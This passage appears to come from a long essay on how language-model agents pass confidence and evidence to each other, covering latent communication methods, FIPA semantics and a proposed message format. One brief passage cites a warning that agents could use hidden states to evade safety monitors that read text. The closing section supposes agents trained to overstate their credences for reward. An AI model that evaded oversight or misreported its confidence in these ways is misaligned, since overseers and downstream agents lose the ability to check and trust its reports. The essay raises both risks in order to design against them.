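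The instruction to share only the important parts probably encouraged the agents to drop hedges, and few real systems pass a message through 100 agents. Doubt can also disappear without changing a word like "probably". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) examines summaries that turn a limited, quantified finding into a general claim. If A reports that the upgrade worked on 14 of 15 servers and a relay writes that it works on the company's servers, B loses the evidence it needs to judge the risk.

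Agents might preserve a number in a labeled field better than a hedge in a sentence. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed sets of twelve facts along chains of agents in five formats, including ordinary prose and JSON (a standard format for labeled data), and concludes that how much the format matters depends on the model's capability. As the title suggests, even an accurate relay doesn't correct what it receives, so it will pass on a badly calibrated 0.95 as faithfully as a well-calibrated one.

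### What a relay can't add

If a message leaves out A's doubt, a relay that knows only the message can't put it back. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It applies when the relay's output depends on the claim only through the message that the relay received:

information about the claim in the relay's output ≤ information about the claim in the message

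For example, the test suite passes 80 percent of compatible upgrades and 20 percent of incompatible ones, so a pass moves B's credence that an upgrade is compatible from 0.5 to 0.8. If the relay reports the wrong result one time in ten, it will report a pass for 74 percent of compatible upgrades and 26 percent of incompatible ones, so a reported pass should move B's credence only to 0.74. On average, the information B gets about the upgrade falls from 0.28 bits to 0.17.

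The relay can't raise the first figure by sounding more confident. If it writes "definitely compatible" whenever the upgrade passes, B should still be at 0.8, because the only evidence is still one test. B would be wrong to move to 0.99 because of the word "definitely".

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) extend this reasoning to networks of agents in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They prove that if all the agents work from the same evidence, the network can't make better decisions than a single ideal agent with that evidence. In theory, then, adding a critic or reviewer helps only if it brings in new evidence, such as the result of a tool call.

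They also prove how much accuracy is lost when a message leaves information out. Under the Brier score, the loss is the average squared difference between the credence the full evidence supports and the credence the message supports. When A sends "it is compatible" equally often at 0.8 and at 0.99, B's best credence is 0.895, which is 0.095 away from each, so the average Brier score is worse by only 0.009. Yet the message nearly doubles B's average cost, because B then tests every upgrade.

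The theorem has two limits. A relay can pass on everything it received, so the theorem doesn't make any loss inevitable. The theorem also compares real agents with an ideal one that draws every conclusion its evidence supports. Language models overlook things, so a second agent may improve a decision by noticing an arithmetic mistake, even without new evidence about the world.

### Estimating the uncertainty afresh

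B may not need A's uncertainty if it can judge the result for itself. A's opinion is only one way for B to find out whether the upgrade is compatible. If A hands over code that B can run or a proof that B can check, B's own estimate may be much better than A's stated confidence. Shi and colleagues accept that receivers often need to make such estimates. They object to estimating from the message alone, which matters less when B can also get evidence elsewhere.

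Without such evidence, B can only judge whether the result is plausible. Singh and Pawar tested this kind of check by giving four models the researcher's output without the filings. The altered figures in that output were still in their original form. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 98 percent of the altered percentages and 86 percent of the altered dollar amounts. Llama-3-70B found 71 percent and 49 percent. A large change to a percentage often looks absurd, but a cost figure that is 13 percent too high can easily look plausible. These rates count only the altered figures, so a model could also raise its rate by flagging figures more readily, including correct ones.

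A question's apparent difficulty is also a poor guide to how unsure the sender was. In the HotpotQA experiment, uncertainty was high for 78 percent of questions labeled easy, 82 percent of those labeled medium and 77 percent of those labeled hard.

A receiver may also accept a result without assessing it. Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *On the Uncertainty of Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of agents built on small Llama and Qwen models. The Llama agents tended to reuse each other's answers without checking them, which let errors spread, while the Qwen agents more often checked and revised their answers. Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a group's answer was right, mainly from the entropy of the agents' token probabilities. Using it to choose between several answers improved accuracy for every arrangement of agents and every task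 they tested. So a fresh estimate can be useful, but this one relied on records from inside all the agents, including the senders, and a receiver that has only text can't calculate it.

B can make a better estimate if A sends its evidence with its result. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents send the orchestrator three things: a summary of their progress, doubts and obstacles; a request for any change of plan; and the tool results that support their report. Removing any of the three lowered the success rate on GAIA2, a set of test tasks for agents. Removing the tool results lowered it most, because the orchestrator could no longer judge how reliable the report was.

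An orchestrator can also question the sender repeatedly instead of relying on one message. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a controller that samples several answers from a worker, calculates their semantic entropy, and uses it to decide whether to prompt the worker again or give the task to another one. This recovers information that a single answer leaves out, but the worker has to do the job several times.

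Fresh estimates usually cost something. In the upgrade example, B can always find out for itself by running a test, at a cost of 1. A's credence is valuable because B can use it to tell which upgrades don't need a test.

The value of sending a probability depends on how well calibrated it is. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* compares agents that send each other probabilities with agents that send only their chosen actions, in a simple artificial setting and in a maze that the agents solve together. Sending probabilities led to better decisions when the probabilities were calibrated, but the advantage could disappear when they were biased. Correcting the bias in the messages consistently improved the agents' decisions.

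## Would passing internal states work better than passing words?

Each time a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary but outputs only one token. Agents can avoid losing the rest of this information by exchanging the numbers a model computes internally instead of the words it writes. Researchers call this latent communication. It works best when the sender has information the receiver lacks, but so far it has conveyed only slightly more information than a short text summary.

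### Four things to send

*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes CIPHER, an early attempt to let models communicate without words. A model converts each token it reads into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. With CIPHER, the sender sends the average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token. Suppose A gives 0.8 to "compatible" and 0.2 to "incompatible", and the embeddings of the two words are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A then sends (0.8, 0.2), whereas in ordinary text B would get one word or the other.

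These weights are still probabilities of words, so they depend on the temperature setting. Pham and colleagues chose the temperatures that gave the most accurate answers, so the weights in a CIPHER message needn't match any credence the sender has.

Later methods send states from deeper inside the model. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, describes embeddings as the least informative option because they leave out the model's intermediate computations, which hidden states include. The attention cache (or key-value cache) holds even more. The model stores numbers in this cache at every layer for each token it reads, then uses them to process later tokens.

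*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a method for sending hidden states. The sender writes a plan, and the receiver gets the last-layer hidden state behind each token instead of the token itself. A model computes its token probabilities from this state, so the message contains what CIPHER would send and more. A small trained network, the adapter, converts the states into a form the receiver can use. During training, the researchers sometimes gave the receiver states from the wrong task and rewarded it for responding differently to them, so that it wouldn't learn to ignore its messages. They also trained a sender to compress a message of several hundred states into as few as eight.

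*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, in which the sender passes internal states instead of words. The sender feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, typically for 40 to 80 steps, and then passes its whole attention cache to the receiver, a copy of the same model. The receiver puts this cache in front of its own, so it can use the sender's instructions, evidence and unwritten reasoning as if it had processed them itself. Zou and colleagues prove that the receiver's output is the same as it would be if it took in the sender's outputs directly.

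*KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) also sends caches, but only from some layers, favoring middle layers and those where the model pays most attention to the text. Only the sender sees the document, and only the receiver sees the question. The sender therefore has no answer to be confident about, and passes on only evidence it has already processed.

| Method | What B must share with A | Result compared with text |
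|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | The same set of tokens | 0.5 to 5.0 percent better on reasoning tasks |
| Interlat | An adapter trained on A's hidden states | 70.5% of simulated household tasks completed, against 64.3% |
| LatentMAS | The same model | 2.8 to 4.6 percent more accurate on average, with over 70 percent fewer output tokens |
| KVComm | The same base model | Score of 0.65 on HotpotQA, against 0.43 |

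Some of these gains shrank or disappeared in other comparisons. When Shi, Chiesa and colleagues retested CIPHER on tasks where only the sender had the document, it beat text in 6 of 24 comparisons and lost in 16. Interlat's lead was smaller against a single agent trained on written plans. That agent completed 67.1 percent of the familiar household tasks and 64.9 percent of the new ones, where Interlat completed 65.4 percent.

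The two agents don't always have to be the same model. With Interlat, a Llama receiver trained on a Qwen model's hidden states did about as well as one trained on Llama states. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a method for sharing attention caches between models of different families and sizes.

### Does the receiver use the message?

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that A's information reached B, because extra numbers in B's context might affect its accuracy for other reasons. Two groups tested for this by replacing A's message with one A produced for a different question.

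In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) first tested whether a sender could pass on facts the receiver couldn't otherwise know. The sender read four made-up pairings of nonsense words, and the receiver answered a multiple-choice question about them. When the sender's attention cache was passed using LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B, the receiver got all 500 questions right in each of three runs. When the sender had read irrelevant pairings, the receiver got about 24 percent right, roughly the rate for guessing among four options. When the receiver got the cache from another question, its answer usually fitted that cache. So an attention cache can carry evidence, and the receiver may rely on it even when it belongs to the wrong question. But the receiver also got every question right when the researchers put the pairings in its prompt as text.

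The content of the cache mattered much less on standard tests, which the receiver could do without help. In all seven tests with Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues ruled out a gain of 2.8 points or more from using a matching cache instead of a mismatched one. They chose that threshold because it was the average gain reported for LatentMAS when agents worked in sequence. On medical questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4, so most of the benefit there came from having a normal cache, whatever it was about.

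The other methods conveyed less information in the test with made-up facts. When KVComm was set to send 11 of 36 layers, the receiver answered about 32 percent of questions correctly with the matching cache and 23 percent with a cache from another question. For Cache-to-Cache, Cheng and colleagues found no reliable difference between the matching cache and one from another question.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports a similar pattern for LatentMAS on competition mathematics. LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.0 points, but accuracy still rose by 8.3 points when the messages came from other questions. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 10.0 and 8.1 points. The tests used only 60 and 40 questions, so it is uncertain exactly how much of each gain depended on the messages matching the question.

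Zhang and Emu also distinguish between what a message contains and what the receiver uses. A's message might contain its doubt, so that a probe could predict from the message whether A's answer is right, without that doubt affecting anything B does.

### How LProp works

Most latent communication is meant to pass on more content with fewer tokens. Shi and colleagues, who introduced the term "confidence laundering", argue that handoffs also need something designed to carry uncertainty in more detail than a single score. The same group has now built such a system, described in *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It has a risk reader that estimates whether an answer is wrong and a separate carrier that stores the alternatives.

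The risk reader follows A's work one step at a time. At each step it takes a compressed version of A's hidden state, 64 numbers long, and a few simple statistics, such as the length of the output and how improbable its tokens were. It divides its opinion among four levels of risk, evenly spaced from 0.001 to 0.999. After each step, it updates the weight on each level:

new weight ∝ carried-over weight × how well the level fits the new step

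The sign ∝ means the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. A learned rule determines how much weight moves from one level to another between steps. The risk estimate is the weighted average of the four levels, which is 0.5 when the weights are equal. If a step then fits the four levels in the proportions 4, 2, 1 and 1, and no weight moves between levels, the estimate falls to 0.29.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, but the reader learns how well each level fits from answers labeled right or wrong. So it estimates how likely A is to be wrong, which may differ from how unsure A is. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, the reader separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.808. Semantic entropy, which used ten runs per question but no labels, reached 0.753.

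For each candidate answer, the carrier stores the answer itself, a weight, and hidden content made up of 64 numbers. The weights add up to 1 and come from the scores the model gives each answer. To get the hidden content for a yes-or-no question, the system adds "yes" to the end of A's prompt and records the resulting hidden state, then does the same with "no". In the upgrade example, the carrier might hold "compatible" with weight 0.8 and "incompatible" with weight 0.2, each with numbers that reflect what A had read.

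For open-ended questions, the candidates are four answers that A generates, plus a category for everything else. If the right answer isn't among the four, B can't recover it.

When B receives new evidence, LProp revises the weights. For yes-or-no questions, the rule is

new weight ∝ old weight × eʳ

where r is a learned adjustment for each answer. Suppose r is 0.7 higher for "compatible" than for "incompatible". The odds are then multiplied by e^0.7, or about 2, so they rise from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, and the weight on "compatible" rises from 0.8 to 0.89. The difference between the two adjustments thus has the same role as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It can also depend on the hidden content, so a network could in principle learn to give less weight to evidence that resembles what A has already seen.

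To calculate r, LProp compares the network's response to the new evidence with its response to a reference, such as the question alone or the previous evidence. If the two responses are the same, this comparison leaves the weights unchanged. The update can also revise the hidden content for the next handoff. With more than two candidates, LProp may first average the carrier's weights with those the model would give on the public evidence alone. A learned gate controls how much each set counts.

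The language model stays unchanged. LProp's smaller networks learn from questions with known answers, using a logarithmic loss and a Brier penalty, both proper scoring rules.

### Giving the sender private evidence

Shi and colleagues tested LProp by giving A evidence that B never saw. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They split each passage into three parts and gave A only the first. B received the question, A's carrier and the second part, and later the third. B could learn about the first part only through the carrier. A and B were the same model in different roles.

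With Qwen3-8B on BoolQ, LProp gave B's final confidence an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.704 for the next best method, AUQ. AUQ works through text. The agent keeps its stated confidence and explanations in memory and reconsiders when it is unsure. LProp answered 83.1 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 78.7 percent for the most accurate other method. It processed an average of 578 tokens per question, while AUQ processed 4,733. LProp also had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of two models and four question sets.

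LProp has an advantage in this comparison because its networks were trained on 4,096 BoolQ questions with known answers, while AUQ relies on prompting. LProp's lead therefore doesn't by itself show that hidden states carry uncertainty better than words.

One recorded case shows how B can correct A. On a multiple-choice statistics question, A put 0.92 weight on a wrong option and 0.05 on the right one. The weight on the right option rose to 0.77 after B received a worked solution, and to 0.87 after a check of that solution. The researchers picked this case afterwards to illustrate the method, and B might have found the answer from the worked solution alone.

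### What the hidden content adds

A could send the candidates and their weights as ordinary text, so we need to know whether the hidden content adds anything. Shi and colleagues retrained LProp and compared it with versions in which A sent something else. The table gives the number of correct answers with Qwen3-8B. Of the two versions with weights only, one had B use LProp's own network and the other had B use a different network of almost the same size.

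| What A sends | BoolQ (1,000 questions) | StrategyQA (480) | Mathematics (314) | HotpotQA (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and hidden content | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |
| 128-token summary of A's private evidence | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Weights only, different network | 819 | 334 | 276 | 247 |
| Weights only, LProp's network | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |

On BoolQ, the hidden content seems to have added closer to 21 right answers than 59. The full system got 840 right, and the different network, which had only A's weights, got 819. The weights-only version of LProp got just 781, 59 fewer than the full system, but it seems to have made poor use of its inputs. A gain of 21 answers, or 2.1 percentage points, is about as large as the margin of error for one score on 1,000 questions. Still, the full system came first on all four sets, so a small advantage is likely.

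The text summary came even closer, with B getting 74.4 percent of all 2,306 questions right, compared with 75.9 percent with the hidden content. Shi and colleagues don't list the text summary among the versions for which they retrained the receiver, so text might do better still with a receiver trained for it.

Replacing the hidden content with random numbers lowered the BoolQ result to 747. This shows that B relies on that content, but it isn't good evidence that the content is informative, because random numbers will cause errors in a network that has learned to rely on what it receives. The comparison also counts only right answers, so it doesn't show whether hidden content makes B's confidence more accurate.

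### Is this the credence itself?

One argument for passing internal states is that text discards much of what they contain. By the data-processing inequality, words that A generates from its internal state can't contain more information about the upgrade than the state does. Du and colleagues cite estimates of about 15 bits for a token and 40,000 for a hidden state. But a credence in one claim, to the nearest percent, takes less than 7 bits, so text has room for it. The extra capacity is more useful for other things B may want, such as the rival answers and the evidence behind them. In the HotpotQA comparison described earlier, a hidden state conveyed A's uncertainty better than a text description, but a one-word label would have been better than either.

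Another argument for passing internal states is that it avoids relying on the model's self-report, which often matches its internal signals poorly. LProp uses a weight read from A's scores, so A doesn't have to state how sure it is. But this advantage comes from how the developer measures A's confidence and doesn't depend on how the result reaches B, since the developer could read the same weight and put "0.8" in a text message.

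The case is stronger when A and B are copies of one model. If a credence is a state that guides what an agent does, then putting that state where it guides B in the same way would come closer to transmitting the credence than any description could. In the activation-swap experiment with Gemma, a hidden state from one question changed the model's confidence rating on another, but the model was rating its own answers and there was no second agent. The LatentMAS experiments involve separate agents, but they swap messages between questions. To test for credence, researchers would need to compare caches from senders that gave the same answer with different degrees of confidence, and see whether the receivers' confidence also differed.

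Critics can reply that a vector means nothing without something trained to read it. When Du and colleagues removed Interlat's adapter, the receiver's success rate on familiar tasks fell from 70.5 percent to 4.1 percent. In LProp, a carrier made for one model generally won't work with another, even if both are choosing between the same answers. Hidden states are therefore a code that a model has to learn to read, as text is. That doesn't make them worse than text, but it removes the main reason for thinking that they deliver the credence and text only describes it. The objection is weaker for copies of one model, which share the code because they share learned weights. Even so, Cheng and colleagues found that a small Llama model couldn't use LatentMAS caches in either configuration they tried.

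B can also use A's internal state without coming to share A's uncertainty. LatentMAS and KVComm give B access to what A has read, but B may reach a different conclusion from it. This transfers evidence, which may well be what B needs, but A's credence could be lost. By contrast, LProp starts B with A's weights on yes-or-no questions, so their credences match at first, but only because B has no opinion of its own before the handoff. They would match just as well if A sent the weights as digits.

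Many developers can't use these methods. LProp and Interlat need hidden states, which the companies behind closed models generally don't provide. Agents that communicate through Agent2Agent have no access to each other's internals either.

People can't read the messages directly. CIPHER's can be turned back into text by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is closest, but this discards the weights again. For example, (0.8, 0.2) becomes just "compatible". Zou and colleagues provide a debugging mode that converts an agent's unwritten reasoning into text. Du and colleagues warn that agents could use hidden states to get around safety checks that monitor language, and they expect failures to be harder to trace. If B deploys an upgrade that breaks the system, the developer can read a text log to check whether A expressed any doubt, but would have to decode a record of hidden states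 first.

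## What should a message between agents contain?

Developers tried to build belief into agents' messages long before language models could write them. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a group of companies and universities, drew up a standard library of message types for software agents. The library defined each type by what its sender must believe (FIPA, 2002).

### A protocol built on belief

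The most basic type is "inform". A may inform B that the upgrade is compatible only if A believes that it is and doesn't think B already has a view on the question. B may conclude from the message that A believes the claim and wants B to believe it too. Whether B comes to believe it depends on how far B trusts A's sincerity and reliability, so the message discloses A's belief but doesn't guarantee that B will share it.

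FIPA also had an operator for uncertainty, which applies when an agent doesn't quite believe a claim but thinks it more likely than its denial. The operator has no number, so it could cover both 0.55 and 0.89. An agent can't be uncertain of a claim it believes, and it must believe a claim to inform another agent of it. So if a credence of 0.8 falls short of belief, A can't inform B that the upgrade is compatible. "Confirm", the message type for a receiver who is already unsure, also requires A to believe the claim. If B asks whether the upgrade is compatible, the standard reply requires A to believe either that it is or that it isn't.

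A could still inform B about its own state, because the logic allows claims about agents' attitudes. B would then learn that A thinks the upgrade is more likely to be compatible than not, which isn't enough to decide whether to deploy or test. A developer could instead put a number in the content, as in "the probability that the upgrade is compatible is 0.8". A would then have to believe that statement outright, much as Buchanan and Dogramaci think people do when they have a credence.

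This works only if A knows its own state. FIPA's logic assumes that agents know their own attitudes perfectly, so A is uncertain of a claim exactly when it believes that it is. Language models don't meet this condition, because their stated confidence often differs from their internal signals.

Munindar Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects to defining messages by beliefs and intentions. Developers build agents in different ways, and some programs may store a list labelled "beliefs" while others don't, so no uniform method can determine what all of them believe. If A informs B of something A doesn't believe, A breaks the standard, but nobody can detect it. FIPA conceded that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms. Singh wanted messages to have a social meaning instead, based on what agents can publicly expect of each other.

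The objection is somewhat weaker for language models, because researchers can inspect a model's token probabilities and hidden states. But those measures often disagree, so a field defined as "the sender's credence" would still be hard to check. If the field is instead defined as "the share of ten runs that gave this answer", anyone with the logs can check it by counting the runs. Developers should, where possible, define each field by something others can verify.

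With Agent2Agent, developers can add a confidence number to a message, but those on both sides have to agree on what it means.

### What the number applies to

An agent can pass on a confidence score accurately and still mislead the agent that receives it. In their survey of uncertainty in systems built from language models, Xia and colleagues argue that failures to communicate uncertainty often involve what a score means before they involve its accuracy. They treat the score as one part of a record that also includes what the score is about, what decision it serves, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it.

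They call it "object drift" when a number about one thing comes to stand for another. Suppose A is 0.95 confident that the upgrade will install, and 80 percent of upgrades that install also work with the company's database, so the chance that this one will do both is 0.76. If A sends only "upgrade: 0.95", B will deploy, at an expected loss of 2.4.

A number can also be used for a purpose it doesn't suit, which Xia and colleagues call "role mismatch". For example, a score that ranks upgrades well can help B decide which to test first but be too poorly calibrated to compare with a threshold of 0.9. They also describe a risk that systems that attach uncertainty to parts of a graph or a probabilistic program may keep the value but lose its link to the part it qualifies. A relay could cause a similar loss in a handoff by turning five claims with five credences into one paragraph with an average.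 The survey doesn't measure how often these failures occur, but they are easy to guard against.

The claim should therefore be specific enough to score later. "Compatible" is too vague. "Version 4.2 will run on the payroll servers for a week without a failure" will turn out true or false, and B can see whether its decision depends on it.

The message should name the agent whose credence it is and the method that produced the number. In *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, an orchestrator used the spread of a worker's repeated answers to decide whether to seek more work. Accuracy rose from 19 to 41 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but fell from 68 to 54 percent on HotpotQA. The study suggests that the method helps when answers are vague or unstable, but not when a worker lacks a fact or retrieves the wrong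 evidence. B should therefore expect "0.8, from repeated answers" to give some protection against random slips but very little against a mistake that A makes consistently.

### What lies behind the number

B also needs to separate what A found from what A assumed, since a prior is not new evidence. A can send either its credence before the check or the likelihood ratio of what it found. If B also has A's final credence, it can calculate the other. The ratio is easier to use because B can multiply its own odds by it. It is also easier to verify when it comes from a test with known results on past upgrades.

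If A has several pieces of evidence, it should give a ratio for each, so that B can leave out any it has already counted. Each item needs an identifier, such as a log number or a page's address and date, because two agents may describe the same page so differently that B mistakes it for two pages. If a test and a web page both rely on the vendor's data, they aren't independent, so A should give one ratio for the pair.

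The message should list the possibilities that A hasn't ruled out. For a question with many possible answers, that means listing the rival answers and A's credence in each. For a yes-or-no claim, it means listing the ways the claim could be false. Some debate systems in Xia and colleagues' survey already have agents report their confidence and what they are still unsure of.

A should also say what would change its mind. If one more test would move A's credence from 0.8 to 0.3, B may want to run that test. If no practical test would move it much, B may as well decide now.

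A shouldn't report its own track record, because it may have no memory of its earlier runs and B would have to trust A's account of how trustworthy A is. B can look up the record in a log that the developer keeps if the message gives the model version, the prompt version and the kind of task.

### The upgrade example as a full message

Here is what A might send. The numbers are invented.

| Field | What A sends |
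|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 will run on the payroll servers for a week without a failure |
| Credence and method | 0.8, stated by A after finishing its check |
| Starting credence | 1/3, the share of similar upgrades that worked |
| Evidence | Vendor's notice N12, likelihood ratio 2; test-suite log T118 (passed), likelihood ratio 4 |
| Ways it could be false | Faulty database driver, 0.15; another fault, 0.05 |
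| Key to A's record | Upgrade checks, model version 3, prompt version 7 |
| What would change A's mind | A driver check, which would move A to 0.94 if passed and 0 if failed |

B first makes sure that its decision depends on this claim. It can then check A's arithmetic. A credence of 1/3 is odds of 1 to 2, and multiplying by 2 and then by 4 gives 4 to 1, or 0.8. If the figures didn't fit together, B would have reason to doubt that A's credence came from the evidence listed.

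B's own credence is 0.7, or odds of 2.33 to 1. It started from the same base rate as A, and it has read the vendor's notice and some customers' reports. Since B has already counted the base rate and the notice, it multiplies its odds only by 4, the factor for the test suite. This gives a credence of 0.903, just enough to deploy. If A had sent only its starting and final credences, B would have multiplied its odds by 8, counting the notice twice, and reached 0.95.

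B now looks up A's record and finds that A has reported a passed test suite for 80 percent of compatible upgrades and 30 percent of incompatible ones. The suite may be weaker than A thinks, or A may misread some failures, but B doesn't need to know which. The likelihood ratio of A's report is about 2.7, not 4, so B's credence should be 0.86. Deploying at once would have an expected loss of 1.4, compared with 1 for a full test.

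B can use the remaining fields to find an option with a lower expected loss. Suppose that checking the driver alone adds 0.3 to the loss and always detects a faulty driver. A puts three quarters of the risk on the driver. If B accepts that split, its credence is about 0.10 that the driver is faulty and 0.035 that something else is. B can check the driver, drop the upgrade if the driver fails (which adds no loss in this example) and deploy if it passes. The expected loss is 0.3 + 10 × 0.035, or 0.65.

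The weak point is A's ability to supply these figures. Anyone can calculate the likelihood ratio for a test suite with logged results, but the ratio for a vendor's notice is largely A's judgment, as is the split between a faulty driver and other faults. A should mark which figures come from records and which it estimated, so that B can decide how much to rely on each.

### Testing the parts of a message

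In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, removing tool results from subagents' messages did the most harm. This supports sending sources and test logs, but the experiment is weak evidence about confidence numbers because it removed the subagents' reports of uncertainty, progress and obstacles all at once. Each result is also an average of only two runs on a single set of tasks.

In one recorded case, a message helped without including a numerical credence. A subagent had to find the 2020 population estimate that Wikipedia gave for Greenland as of January 1, 2021. After 26 steps it had found only other years' figures. It reported that the estimate was unresolved, explained that the current page gave more recent figures, and asked for access to older versions. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's page history. The subagent found the figure,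 56,081, at its next step. If it had instead reported only a credence of 0.2 in one of the later figures, the orchestrator would have known to be careful but not what to do.

### Tracking uncertainty outside the message

The software that runs the agents can also track uncertainty, as *PropUQ-MAS* does. Its rule combines the chance that an agent made a new mistake with the chance that it accepted an error from one of the messages it read:

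risk = 1 − (1 − own risk) × (1 − a₁r₁) × (1 − a₂r₂) × …

Here r₁ is the risk that the first message is wrong and a₁ is how fully the agent accepted it, from 0 to 1.

In one case, agents had to work out how many hours each of four painters worked. Two agents wrongly divided the hours by four, with risks of 0.2 and 0.3. A third got the right answer, with a risk of 0.05. A summarizing agent accepted the three messages at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and gave the wrong answer with an own risk of only 0.1. The rule gives

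1 − 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 ≈ 0.47

A developer who saw only the summarizer's 0.1 would have had little reason to check.

The method still relies partly on self-reports. Each agent reports how far it accepted each message, and in one version it also states its own confidence. The acceptance reports track behavior. When a sender was wrong, receivers with the lowest acceptance scores repeated the error 5 percent of the time, and those with the highest scores did so 97 percent of the time. But most of the benefit came from counting the earlier agents' risk, rather than from weighting it by acceptance. In eight of nine comparisons, treating every message as fully accepted lowered the AUROC by at most 0.015.

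The rule also assumes that every accepted message adds risk. Suppose two agents each report a result with a risk of 0.2, and an orchestrator accepts both without adding any risk of its own. The rule gives a risk of 0.36. That is right if the orchestrator needs both results, as with two steps of a calculation whose errors are independent. But if the agents independently gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the risk should fall to about 0.06. The software therefore needs information about how the messages relate to each other, which is another reason to state the claim exactly.

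A second approach, described in *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), calculates a single uncertainty score from the token probabilities of a finished run, without asking the agents anything or making extra model calls. It starts with the log-probability of each response. When an agent revises its answer after reading others, its running score moves toward the new answer's score, and moves further if the other agents were more confident than that agent had been. The system's score is based on the average over all responses in the run.

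With GPT-4o mini, the probability of the final answer alone had an average AUROC of 0.615 across ten combinations of task and system. Averaging over the whole run raised the AUROC to 0.715, and adjusting for the other agents' confidence raised it to 0.740. So most of the improvement came from the earlier responses, which an agent that receives only the final answer never sees.

A developer can use the score to decide which runs to inspect, but B can't use it directly. It is an average of log-probabilities, so someone would have to check it against past outcomes before comparing it with a threshold of 0.9. It also covers the whole run, not one claim. Longer responses tend to have lower total probabilities, so the score may partly measure length. It also requires token probabilities, which some closed models don't provide.

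### Costs and incentives

Longer messages use more tokens, but they can lower the total cost of a task. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, communication made up about 35 percent of the cost per task on GAIA, a set of research tasks, and 9 percent on GAIA2. The system still cost 11 percent less than the cheapest rival tested on GAIA and 36 percent less on GAIA2. Its subagents could ask for different tools or instructions instead of continuing with unsuitable ones, so the saving came from the system's whole design and not just from better messages.

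In the upgrade example, B's expected loss is 1.4 if it deploys on the plain statement and 0.65 if it receives the full message. That reduction could easily justify a few hundred tokens, but not if a failure would do almost no harm or B was going to test anyway. A sensible default is to send the claim, the credence, its method and the identifiers of the evidence, and let B ask for the rest. Repeated sampling adds more computation than the longer message does, because generating four extra answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one. Passing on hidden states might save tokens, but neither B's developer nor an auditor could read the message.

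False precision is harder to avoid, because a language model will fill in a required number whether or not it had an estimate before. The form should therefore accept a range or "no estimate". A range is enough whenever both ends lead to the same decision. If B's credence is between 0.75 and 0.85, B should choose the full test over immediate deployment at every point in that range, so a more precise number wouldn't change its choice. If the range is 0.85 to 0.95, B has a reason to ask A for more evidence.

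Senders may also learn to overstate their credences. Suppose training rewards A whenever B deploys an upgrade without testing. B does this only when A reports a credence above 0.9, so A gets the most reward by reporting 0.95 for every upgrade. B could discover from A's record that these reports are often wrong, but it couldn't recover the differences between upgrades that A no longer reports. The reward should depend on whether the claim proves true, as in a Brier-type score, and not on whether B accepts it. This requires outcomes for rejected claims too. If B discards every result to which A assigns a credence below 0.5, nobody learns whether those low credences were right, so the developer needs to check a random sample of the discarded results.

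FIPA put insincere agents outside the scope of its standard. Developers of language-model agents can't do the same, because training can reward exaggeration without anyone intending it. They can reduce the harm by having the testing software attach its logs directly to the message. A could still overstate its credence, but B could check it against the original test results.
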